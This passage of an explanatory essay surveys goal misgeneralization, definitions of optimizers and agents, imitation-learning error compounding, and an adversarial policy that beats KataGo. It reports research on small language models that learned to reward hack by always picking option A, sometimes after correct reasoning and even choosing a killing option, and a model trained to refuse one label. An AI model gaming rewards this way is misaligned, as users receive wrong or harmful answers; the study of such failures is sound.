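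The researchers found a similar failure in a maze game that Barnett had proposed in 2019. The agent earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. After training with twice as many chests as keys, it faced mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the on-screen pictures of keys that show how many it has.

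### How many exceptions are enough?

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and more random levels helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level also learned to collect coins in the rest of it.

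Other tasks need more exceptions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept favouring the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. The threshold was similar in a version with keys and chests, but only about 1% when the cheese usually lay on a dish.

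They also explain why a few exceptions may have no effect. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of training levels. A policy that always heads for the corner can lose points only in those levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If α is 1%, for example, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average is within ε of the best, it may stop at this policy when α is no larger than ε. This result shows that failure is possible, not that it will happen. Failure is possible because training fits the policy to an average, as amortization generally does.

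Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training on levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more of those levels. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. In the corner task, the practical versions worked when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of mazes. The strongest version, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, worked at every nonzero share they tried, down to 1 in 100,000. In the game with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it used an estimate of the best score.

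All of this depends on rewarding the right behaviour in the rare levels. A few blue pads between flags could train the lander to use the flags, if some process generates those pads and landing on them earns the same reward as landing on any other pad.

### Which feature a policy follows

Barnett assumed that the lander would rely on colour. In a similar experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape.

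Later agents mostly did the reverse, with shape generally influencing their choices more than colour did. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned to reach one object, and the others then trained again with a second. Each agent then faced all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair. The two studies used different objects and mazes, so neither supports a general rule about which feature a policy will follow.

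The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since no agent had been rewarded for choosing between the objects in these pairs.

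The scores predict choices that the researchers did not use to fit them, which complicates Barnett's remark about fitted objectives. But this doesn't show that the networks contain such scores or use them to compare objects.

Agents trained on two objects in turn still favoured features of the first, even when the second did not share them. If the objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features.

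### Language models that choose option A

Researchers have since produced similar failures in small language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by rewarding correct answers. The correct answer was option A in all 1,266 training questions, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward, just as seeking flags and seeking red ground did for the lander.

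They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly kept solving the problems. All were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, far weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

Some models solved a problem but still chose A. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two drinks differed in price by $2, which was option D, but answered A. A strict check of the numbers in the models' written reasoning found this in 19% of answers from Qwen2.5-3B, while another language model used as a judge found it in 66%, so the true frequency is uncertain. These cases resemble Barnett's agent with capable subroutines, because the reasoning works but an outer rule determines the answer.

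The habit also spread to other questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A in 77% of 50 questions on subjects such as biology and logic, up from 27%. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it honestly, it chose killing in 84% of 50 trials when that was option A, but never when it was option B. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, it still chose killing in 70% of trials when that was option A. Mishra and colleagues caution that they tested this choice with only one prompt.

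In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a small model to contain something like Barnett's separate cases. They first taught it to imitate two characters, Alice, who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob, who does the opposite. The model initially answered as each character about half the time.

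The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model came to answer almost always as Alice, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. The model could still answer them, since only the label differed, but the reward had selected a character that was useful under one label and refused under the other. The failure was deliberately artificial, so it shows that training can produce such a result but not how often it does.

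### Skills that fail with a small change

The CoinRun agent kept its skill when the coin moved, but many trained agents lose theirs after changes that make a game no harder for people. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. Most variations simplified the game, for example by stopping the traffic on a road the player has to cross. Every type of agent did significantly worse overall, though one type still averaged above the level of expert players. A comparison group of 128 people adapted much better than the agents.

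In the table-tennis game Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up and down with the ball, and agents learn to work out the ball's position from the paddle's. When the researchers made the opponent stand still while the ball was travelling towards the agent, the agent played worse, even though the ball was still visible. Maps of the parts of the image that influenced an agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which could have led an observer to think the agent was following the ball.

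Blüml and colleagues call both the CoinRun and Pong policies misaligned because each relies on the wrong feature, but the effects differ. Moving the coin did not change the enemies or obstacles from training, so the CoinRun agent could still cross the level. Stopping the opponent's paddle removed the information that the Pong agent was using to hit the ball.

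## Which of these systems count as optimizers

The lunar lander reaches red ground from many starting points but never compares possible moves, so it is an optimizer in the outcome sense but not in the search sense. One more recent proposal tests whether a system's policy would have been different if its actions had had different effects, and another measures how well a goal predicts what the system does. These proposals define "agent" and "goal-directedness" rather than "optimizer", but all three terms describe systems that seem to aim at something.

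### Whether the policy depends on what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A company that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price.

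They illustrate this with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 chance of going the way it chose and a 0.25 chance of slipping the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips with probability 0.75. The two chances swap, so a mouse that has learned about the ice will choose left. A clockwork mouse that always runs right will carry on running right.

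The change has to last many trials, because the mouse needs time to learn about it. Experimenters also have to check why the mouse's rule changes. If they cut the link between its choice and its position, for example by putting it on a random square whatever it does, the rule should stop responding to where the cheese is. If they instead make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the rule should stop responding to the ice. The second result would show that the mouse values its position only as a way to get cheese.

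Kenton and colleagues proved that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies a system's decisions and objectives under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can make any change they need. The answer also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they record the mouse's position but leave out the cheese, the procedure will identify the position as the objective.

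Whether a thermostat passes this test depends on whether its design process is counted as part of the system. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who had known that the heater would cool the room would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that a trained reinforcement learning policy generally isn't an agent, because it no longer changes, but that the training process is.

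A system passes if information about the effects of its actions can reach its policy and change it. Searching is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. When the actuator in the control example was reversed, an optimizer that still had the old value of b in its model made the same bad moves as the stored rule. The longer rule u = −bx/(1 + b²) does no search, but it adapts as soon as it receives the new b.

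### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Daniel Dennett, who had also criticized Block's argument, held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. This is part of what he called the intentional stance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. One calculates it like this:

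1. Express the proposed goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score.
2. For every average score that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This represents an agent with that goal and that level of skill, and assumes as little else as possible.
3. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of predicting by random guessing.

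For a single decision, the formula is

MEG = max over π* of E[ log π*(action) − log(1/number of possible actions) ]

Here π* ranges over the policies from step 2, π*(action) is the probability that such a policy assigns to the action the system took, and E is the average over the situations and actions that actually occur. The logarithms are natural. For several decisions, one adds the terms before averaging.

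Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The policies from step 2 then give each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures skill. The mouse moves at random if β is 0 and always makes the best choice if β is infinite. The best predictions come from β = log 2, which gives the move towards the cheese a probability of

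e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8

The average log probability of the mouse's actions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give it a negative score instead.

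If a system's goal is unknown, a researcher can try many utility functions and take the highest goal-directedness score. But any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can reward the policy's own actions, so the researcher has to choose goals that concern the results of actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little value in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

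In a test on a small simulated grid, an optimal agent scored 37.8 on the measure when its goal was a single square and 16.8 when the goal covered three squares. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

MEG depends only on the probabilities of a system's choices, so it can't distinguish a table from a search program that makes the same choices. The two agents on the open grid are an example. Suppose that each of the 24 cells is a separate decision between four moves, and that all moves on a shortest path are equally good. Eight cells have one best move, and each contributes log 4. The other 16 have two, so the predicting policy gives each a probability of one half, and the cell contributes log(1/2) − log(1/4), or log 2. The total for either agent is

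8 log 4 + 16 log 2 = 22.2

The MEG score of 22.2 matches the earlier calculation of the odds against getting a correct table by chance, because e^22.2 is about 4.3 billion. MEG measures the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, but a table that somebody filled in correctly by luck would also score 22.2.

### Applying the four tests

The table uses the version of Block's machine whose programmers wanted the interrogator to type "yes".

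| System | Searches using an objective | Reaches a target despite disturbances | Would adapt if its actions had different effects | A goal predicts its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation machine | No | Yes, for an hour | Alone, no; with its programmers, yes | Well |
| Chess endgame tables | One move deep if they store values; not if they store moves | Yes, from won positions | Alone, no; with the program that builds them, yes | Well |
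| Precomputed controller | No | Yes, if the actuator works roughly as expected | Alone, no; with its engineers, yes | Well |
| Chess network without a search program | Not established | Often, on familiar boards | Alone, no; with its training, yes | Fairly well |
| Habit | No | Yes, while the action still works | Yes, after enough new experience | Well, until the outcome loses its value |
| Lunar lander | No | Yes, if the target is red ground | Alone, no; with its training, yes | Well for red ground; for the pad, only if it is red |

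A chess endgame program that looks up values in a table meets the search definition, but one that looks up moves does not, even if both play identically. This difference has some practical consequences. If someone edits the first program to choose the worst value instead of the best, it will head for defeat against an opponent who plays to win. The second program would need a new table to do this. Neither can switch to a different aim, such as promoting as many pawns as possible, without new calculations.

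The poker strategy Cepheus is a harder case for MEG, which can give this almost perfect strategy a fairly low score. Suppose that raising and calling are equally profitable against a perfect opponent and that folding is worse. Among policies with the best average result, the most random one raises half the time and calls the other half. Cepheus might raise three quarters of the time, because an opponent could exploit an even mixture. If we treat this as a single decision, its MEG for winning money is log 3 − log 2, or 0.41, while a decision with one best action would score log 3, or 1.10. The score is lower because MEG assumes that an agent has no reason to prefer one equally profitable action to another.

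Whether a chess network searches is judged from the network alone, without the program around it. There is evidence that Leela's network looks ahead, but nobody has shown that it contains an objective by which it scores the alternatives, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires.

The process that forms a habit continues inside the animal after the habit has formed. If a lever stops producing food, a rat that relies on stored values will press less after enough unrewarded presses. Kenton and colleagues' test allows time for this learning, so the rat passes, though it might seem to fail in a brief session. The lander's training ended before its mission, so nothing on board can revise its rules.

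**Systems and the processes that built them.** In the other five cases, the result of the adaptation test depends on whether the process that built the policy counts as part of the system. A good reason to include it is that a grid table filled in by luck and one copied from a search program get the same results on the other three tests but differ on this one. Running the search with "east" and "west" reversed would have produced a different table, whereas the lucky table didn't come from a process that would respond to that change. Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

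Including the process also makes the test easy to pass. The rock in the pipe would pass if it were counted together with a plumber who had picked it for its size, and so would a bottle cap counted together with the person who chose it. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that Kenton and colleagues don't define which variables count as the "mechanisms" that can change. One can draw the same causal model of a mouse with or without them, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

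It also matters whether the process that produced the system is still running. Block's programmers would have written a different table for people who reacted differently, but if they have stopped working on it, the table will not change when people start reacting differently now. For anyone using a finished system, it is useful to know whether something will still update it.

During training, "land on red ground" and "land on the pad" describe the same behaviour, so the lander has the same MEG for both. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG applies only to the distribution of situations used to calculate it. They suggest also measuring behaviour after deliberate changes to the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, to distinguish real goals from those that happen to fit.

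### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

The six cases distinguish reaching a target from searching for a way to reach it. Some researchers suspect that, outside such special cases, capable systems rarely do one without the other. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) asks for a proof of roughly this claim: a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. The probability should approach 1 as the system becomes larger or the pressure to perform well increases.

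Wentworth defines a search process as a distinct part of the system that can take many goals and return a plan for each. It doesn't have to try possible actions one by one. A breadth-first search program that accepts any map and target meets this condition for navigation, but a program that looks up the values of chess positions does not, because it accepts only one goal. A proof that a system behaves as if it had such a part would get "no credit", because the claim is about what is inside the system.

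In the comments, Flint suggested possible counterexamples. A virus can make a whole population cough without having a plan. A computer without a world model can take over other machines by running a prepared attack. Another reader replied that neither is robust, because people develop immunity and programmers fix security holes. A third argued that such an attack is unlikely to exist without a human to write it, so the human should be counted as part of the system. Flint objected that a human is more complicated than the attack and even less likely to arise by chance.

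Flint also described an agent whose world model and planning are hard to separate. It repeatedly samples possible models of the world, scores how well each fits its observations, and adjusts its plan slightly towards what each model favours, giving more weight to models that fit better. In the long run, it should reach the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like, but its memory never contains a single best model. Even a system that does something like modelling and planning might therefore lack the separate parts that Wentworth wants to find.

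A later version, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, came out of a research project in early 2024. It describes a thought experiment of running every policy in a large class in many environments, discarding those that perform poorly, and looking for what the rest have in common. The hope is that they contain a world model, a way of planning and a representation of what they value.

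Lookup tables make the claim false unless some further condition is added. For any policy that performs well, there can be a table that lists the policy's action after every possible series of observations. The table performs just as well, so it survives the selection, but it contains none of the three parts.

The proposed solution is to limit the length of the policy's description. A table needs a row for every history, so it soon exceeds any such limit, while a program that computes its actions doesn't have to grow with the number of histories. Harwood, a member of the project, calculated how large a table must be if it stores its inputs. The limit must still leave room for a real agent, because a ten-line program will do poorly at most tasks.

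The researchers want a formula that takes a model's size, running time and performance, and gives the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. They say this is not yet even a conjecture, because they have not defined most of the terms.

A size limit excludes tables but not simple rules. A very short program can find the exit of a maze without loops by always following the left wall. The lander's three rules would also pass a size limit. Excluding such rules also requires environments varied enough that no simple rule works in most of them. Variety can also help exclude tables, since a larger set of environments may include situations for which a given table has no row.

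Ruling out tables and simple rules would show only that the policy has to compute something complicated. Similarly, the complexity results on universal plans show that for some families of problems no plan can be both small and fast, but they don't show that a small, slow plan has to compare alternatives.

### World models recovered from choices

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a related result in *General agents contain world models* (2025): if an agent is competent at enough different goals, its choices reveal the effects of its actions.

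The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can see the current state, the effects of actions follow fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Given the same goal and history, the agent always chooses the same action. A goal is a series of conditions, each of which must hold now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of conditions in the longest series. For every goal of depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

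Suppose an observer wants to know the probability P that a certain action, taken in a certain state, leads to another particular state. The observer can find out by offering the agent a choice of bets:

1. The goal requires the agent to try the action in that state 20 times.
2. The agent can begin with a move called A, in which case it must reach the other state at most k times. Or it can begin with B, in which case it must reach it more than k times.
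3. The observer repeats the question for different values of k and notes where the agent switches from B to A.

If P is 0.35, the chance of at most 6 successes is 0.42 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.60. A perfect agent therefore chooses B up to k = 6 and A from k = 7. The switch at 7 out of 20 suggests P is about 0.35. The observer can reconstruct how the whole world works by asking such questions about every action and state.

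Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives the original theorem's limit on the error as

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.35, n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value. The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals.

Cifuentes extended the result to agents that choose at random, if δ is less than one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between A and B would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we could learn nothing from its choices.

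The result also holds if the agent sees the state only partly or not at all. The goals have no deadline, so after its first move the agent can wander at random until it has tried the action often enough. It only has to know which bet is better. Cifuentes points out that the goals must refer to the true state of the world. If they refer to what the agent observes, and everything looks the same to it, it can achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about how the world works. Penalizing slow success might also make the result false.

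Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals the agent must handle. The agent only needs to be offered choices between two series, such as several successes in a row or several failures in a row.

All these proofs use only the agent's choices. Cifuentes defines a policy as any mapping from histories and goals to probabilities of actions, which includes a lookup table with a row for every combination of history and goal. Such a table would be enormous, but it would contain a world model in the theorem's sense. An observer could work out that P is 0.35 by comparing rows, although no single row would contain that value.

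The 24-entry grid table does not contain a world model because it covers only one goal. If it also had an entry for moving from the third column to the fourth in one step, and that entry were "east", the table would record something about what "east" does. The other cases also have too narrow a range of goals for the theorem to apply as it stands, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the lander, for example, has a world model.

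The theorem shows that the policy contains information about the world, but not that the agent uses it to compare plans. In a lookup table, whoever filled in the rows may have done all the comparing. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the system runs the search process in Wentworth's claim or contains a separate world model.

### What each definition is useful for

The outcome definition is the right one for predicting effects. Someone who lives near the landing site needs to know where the craft will come down, from which starting points and after which disturbances. Whether the craft compares possible routes matters to them only if that affects where it lands. When the target is unknown, MEG can help because it can compare many proposed goals without examining the system's internals. But calculating MEG requires running different policies in the environment, so a recording of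 the system's behaviour is not enough.

The search definition is more useful for finding and altering an objective inside a system. If a program represents its objective separately and uses it to choose, an engineer may be able to read and replace that objective. The lander has no such objective, so an inspector who looked only for one could miss the problem, as Barnett warned.

However, an engineer can sometimes change a system's target without finding an objective. The stored controller u = −x/2 brings x to zero. If the engineer subtracts 3 from the sensor reading, the command becomes −(x − 3)/2 and the state settles at 3. A camera filter that swapped red and blue would likewise send the lander to the blue pad. This works for the controller because a command has the same effect in every state, but no similarly simple change to the input would turn a chess table into one for promoting pawns.

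Kenton and colleagues' test helps engineers decide where to intervene. If a policy fails the test on its own but passes when considered together with its training process, engineers can't expect it to correct itself, but they can retrain it with the right information.

If Wentworth's claim were proved, the choice between the search and outcome definitions would matter less for compact systems in varied environments, because most such systems that met the outcome definition would also search. The six cases are a poor test of the claim, since each either has a narrow task or needs an enormous table.

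## When the difference from search shows

The two agents on the open grid get the same results because they always make the same moves. The same is true of any two policies that give the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, for every input that can occur.

If both policies start in the same situation, they receive the same input and choose the same action, so the environment changes in the same way. The next input is then also the same, and so on at every later step, however long the run or complicated the environment. If chance plays a part, each course of events has the same probability under both policies.

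The argument assumes that "input" includes everything the choice depends on, such as a record of earlier observations. It also assumes that the environment responds only to the actions, not to how long the system took to choose them.

A policy or table only needs to be correct for the inputs that occur. If the grid agent always starts in the south-west corner and nobody pushes it, the table needs correct entries for just the eight cells on the agent's route. The other 16 entries could all be wrong without affecting the result, unless a push moves the agent into one of those cells.

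Two policies that agree on every possible input will act the same way even after a surprise such as the reversed actuator. If their results differ, either the policies disagree on some input or the difference comes from a factor outside this argument, such as speed.

### Small errors that add up

Most amortized policies only approximate the search or the expert they learned from. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed in 2010 how much worse even a close approximation can perform. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell restated the result and proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010).

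Suppose that an expert performs a task of T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. A learner imitates the expert and chooses a different action with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. Then

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The learner has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of at most ε. A mistake may lead to a state the expert never visited and the training data did not cover, so the learner may go wrong at every remaining step. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound on the expected number of mistakes is 100² × 0.001, or 10. If errors did not compound, it would be 100 × 0.001, or 0.1.

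The figure of 10 is an upper limit, but the true cost can come close to it. If a vehicle never returns to the road after its first mistake, and that step and every later one each add 1 to the cost, its average cost over 100 steps is about 4.9, even though it makes no mistakes about 90% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, ten times as many, the average cost rises about 75-fold to 368.

More demonstrations by the expert may not help, because a good expert seldom gets into trouble and so never shows how to get out of it. Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples in the situations that the learner itself reaches:

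1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's choices.
2. The learner performs the task. For each situation it gets into, the expert indicates what it would have done there.
3. The learner trains again on all the examples collected so far.
4. The process repeats, and the designer keeps whichever version does best in a separate test.

Let ε now be the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and let u be the largest extra cost of one mistake if the expert takes over right after it. The bound on the total extra cost becomes uTε. (DAgger's guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with T.) If the expert can repair any mistake at a cost of 2, the bound for the example is 0.2. But if some mistakes can't be repaired, u may be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. Training on the learner's own states therefore helps most where the expert can recover from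 mistakes.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a floating track, where a kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear controller learned to steer from a small version of the screen image. When the controller trained only on the person's laps, more laps did not reduce its falls because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15.

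In their other game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the exact consequences of future actions, so the learner was amortizing a search. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its examples never showed what to do right next to one. A learner trained only on these examples often got stuck against an obstacle, where the planner could have worked out a jump. With DAgger, the learner eventually learned to free itself, and it covered about 3,000 units in stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300.

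The remedy's drawback is that someone has to run the planner in situations it would never have reached by itself. Training a searchless chess network on its own games addresses the same problem.

### Memory, time and a replaceable goal

Systems that choose the same actions on familiar inputs can also differ in how much memory they need, how long they take to decide, whether they improve when given more time, and whether they can accept a new goal without retraining.

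A comment on Millidge's Conjecture essay describes a case from language models in which all these differences appear. A company can use a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, in two ways. In rejection sampling, the language model writes several answers to each question and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company uses the scores to train the language model to give high-scoring answers on the first attempt.

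Rejection sampling performs internal search, if one counts both models as a single system. It takes more computation for every question, and the reward model has to stay in memory, but making more attempts improves the result. If the company wants an answer in the language model's top 5%, a single attempt has a 5% chance of producing one. With 16 independent attempts the chance is 56%, and with 64 it is 96%. The model trained by reinforcement learning could also write 64 answers, but without the reward model it would have no scores to choose between them.

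Suppose the company now wants answers in simpler language. With rejection sampling, it only has to replace the reward model, whereas the trained model needs more training. (Rejection sampling might then need many attempts if the language model seldom writes simply.)

The two methods may give different answers even to familiar questions. A reward model only approximates what people want, so selecting strongly for a high score can favour answers that score well because of the model's errors. The comment refers to research in which this problem grew along a different curve for each method.

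The time a program takes to choose an action can also change the result of a task, though the equivalence argument assumes it doesn't. If a search program finds the right command only after the vehicle has left the road, it has failed just as if it had chosen the wrong one.

### How far a policy strays from its data

Millidge expects direct optimizers and amortized systems to behave very differently in unfamiliar situations. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can do things unlike anything it has done before, because it works out its best action in each new situation. An amortized system can only extend what it learned from its examples, so its behaviour is likely to stay close to them.

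Millidge argues that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to a problem, while an amortized one would perfectly model the solutions in its data. For example, suppose someone asks a model trained on internet text up to 2022 for a textbook from the year 2100. A better model will more accurately reproduce what people in 2022 would have written if they had tried to imagine such a textbook, but it will not come any closer to a real one.

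Millidge argues that if an AI system is a direct optimizer of unlimited power, its safety depends entirely on choosing the right objective. If it is amortized, designers can also influence it through the choice of data, and its abilities are less likely to improve suddenly. More computation might even make it safer, as long as its data seldom contain dangerous behaviour, because it would model those data more accurately. The remaining danger would be misgeneralization, which Millidge thinks people could in principle predict before using the system. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine both kinds of optimization, mostly amortized, but is highly uncertain about this.

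One objection from readers was that "close to the data" means little if the system generates its own data. A developer with unlimited computation could let an agent explore until its data covered every situation and included the dangerous solutions that a direct optimizer would find. The agent would then learn those solutions, and removing them from the data might be as hard as preventing a search from finding them.

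This is correct in principle, and a developer could cover every case on the walled five-by-five grid, though not in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. The objection has force even if a developer doesn't cover every case, because a large set of generated data can contain behaviour that nobody has looked at, and staying close to such data doesn't guarantee safety.

Another reader thought Millidge had mistaken the limits of present networks for limits of amortization. The reader argued that any task can be described as modelling a distribution, and that a dataset showing exactly what a superintelligent system should do would be enough to produce one by imitation, though the dataset would be hard to get. Somebody else asked why misgeneralization should be predictable. Researchers can measure how errors on familiar data shrink as networks grow, but they can't list all the unfamiliar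 situations, so it is unclear what those measurements imply about errors in those situations.

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin suggests that both sides are partly right. Its behaviour stayed close to its training, as Millidge would predict, but it failed for that reason.

### Search inside the network, or in what it writes

The most direct challenge to the prediction is that an amortized network may contain a direct optimizer. Millidge accepts this but thinks a powerful one would be hard to form in current designs, because a single run of a network has a fixed length and can't repeat or branch as a search program does. A commenter called this overconfident because nobody knows what kinds of network can perform direct optimization, and argued that language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest that they do something close to search internally. Another replied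 that a large collection of learned rules could produce the same behaviour.

The look-ahead in Leela's chess network favours an intermediate answer, since it falls well short of what a search program does.

The argument from the fixed length of a run is weaker for language models trained to reason at length. Such a model writes out its working before it answers, and that text becomes part of its input for each next word. Each run is still a fixed computation, but the text can contain several plans, an assessment of each and a choice between them. Millidge regarded step-by-step prompting, an earlier way of getting models to write out their working, as a very basic form of direct optimization.

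Yang and colleagues' small transformer learned to search a tree over many runs, which shows that limits on a single run don't necessarily apply to a system that reads its own output. If a large language model searches in its written reasoning, giving it more time could take its answers further from its training data, as Millidge expects of direct optimizers.

Written reasoning does not always determine a model's answer, however. Mishra and colleagues' models sometimes solved a problem and then chose option A because of a learned bias toward it.

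### A Go program that searches and still loses

Search can help a program handle unfamiliar situations, as with the Mario planner, which would not get stuck beside an obstacle. But experiments with KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, show that a program that searches can still fail badly in such situations.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. Like Leela, it combines a search program with a network that proposes moves and evaluates positions. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

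Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned from its own moves in those games. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but had no access to the network's parameters. It first played an early version of KataGo without search, then stronger versions, and finally versions with more search.

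The researchers' earliest adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the corrected program and obtained a more serious attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It also works against KataGo without the extra rule:

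| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With the extra rule and 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of games. At that level of search, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two results come from only 50 games each, so the adversary's true win rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 80%. Search clearly helps KataGo, but even 10 million visits do not prevent most of the losses.

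Human amateurs beat the adversary, though KataGo beats professionals. An expert player on the team learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

### Why more search did not fix the mistake

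KataGo's network misjudges positions with rings of stones. The program's model of what a move does is correct, because it uses the exact rules of Go, and its objective is correct too. Yet for most of a game it loses this way, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

The search program relies on these estimates. If a line of play stops before the capture, the network reports that all is well, and the search has no reason to avoid that line. More visits let KataGo look further ahead, but the number of continuations grows rapidly with each move. If it considered just three moves at every turn, 10 million visits would take it only about seven moves deeper than 4,096. (Its actual search is less even than this and follows some lines much further than others.)

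Search corrected almost all of the policy's errors in Sandmann and colleagues' chess puzzles because the network's evaluations were usually right. In KataGo's case, the evaluations themselves are wrong. Search with a learned evaluation can correct a bad first choice, but it corrects a bad evaluation only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

A program that searched every line to the end of the game would not need the network's estimates, so it could not make this mistake. The breadth-first search on the grid works this way, but no computer could search Go this completely. KataGo combines search and amortization, and the adversary exploits the amortized part.

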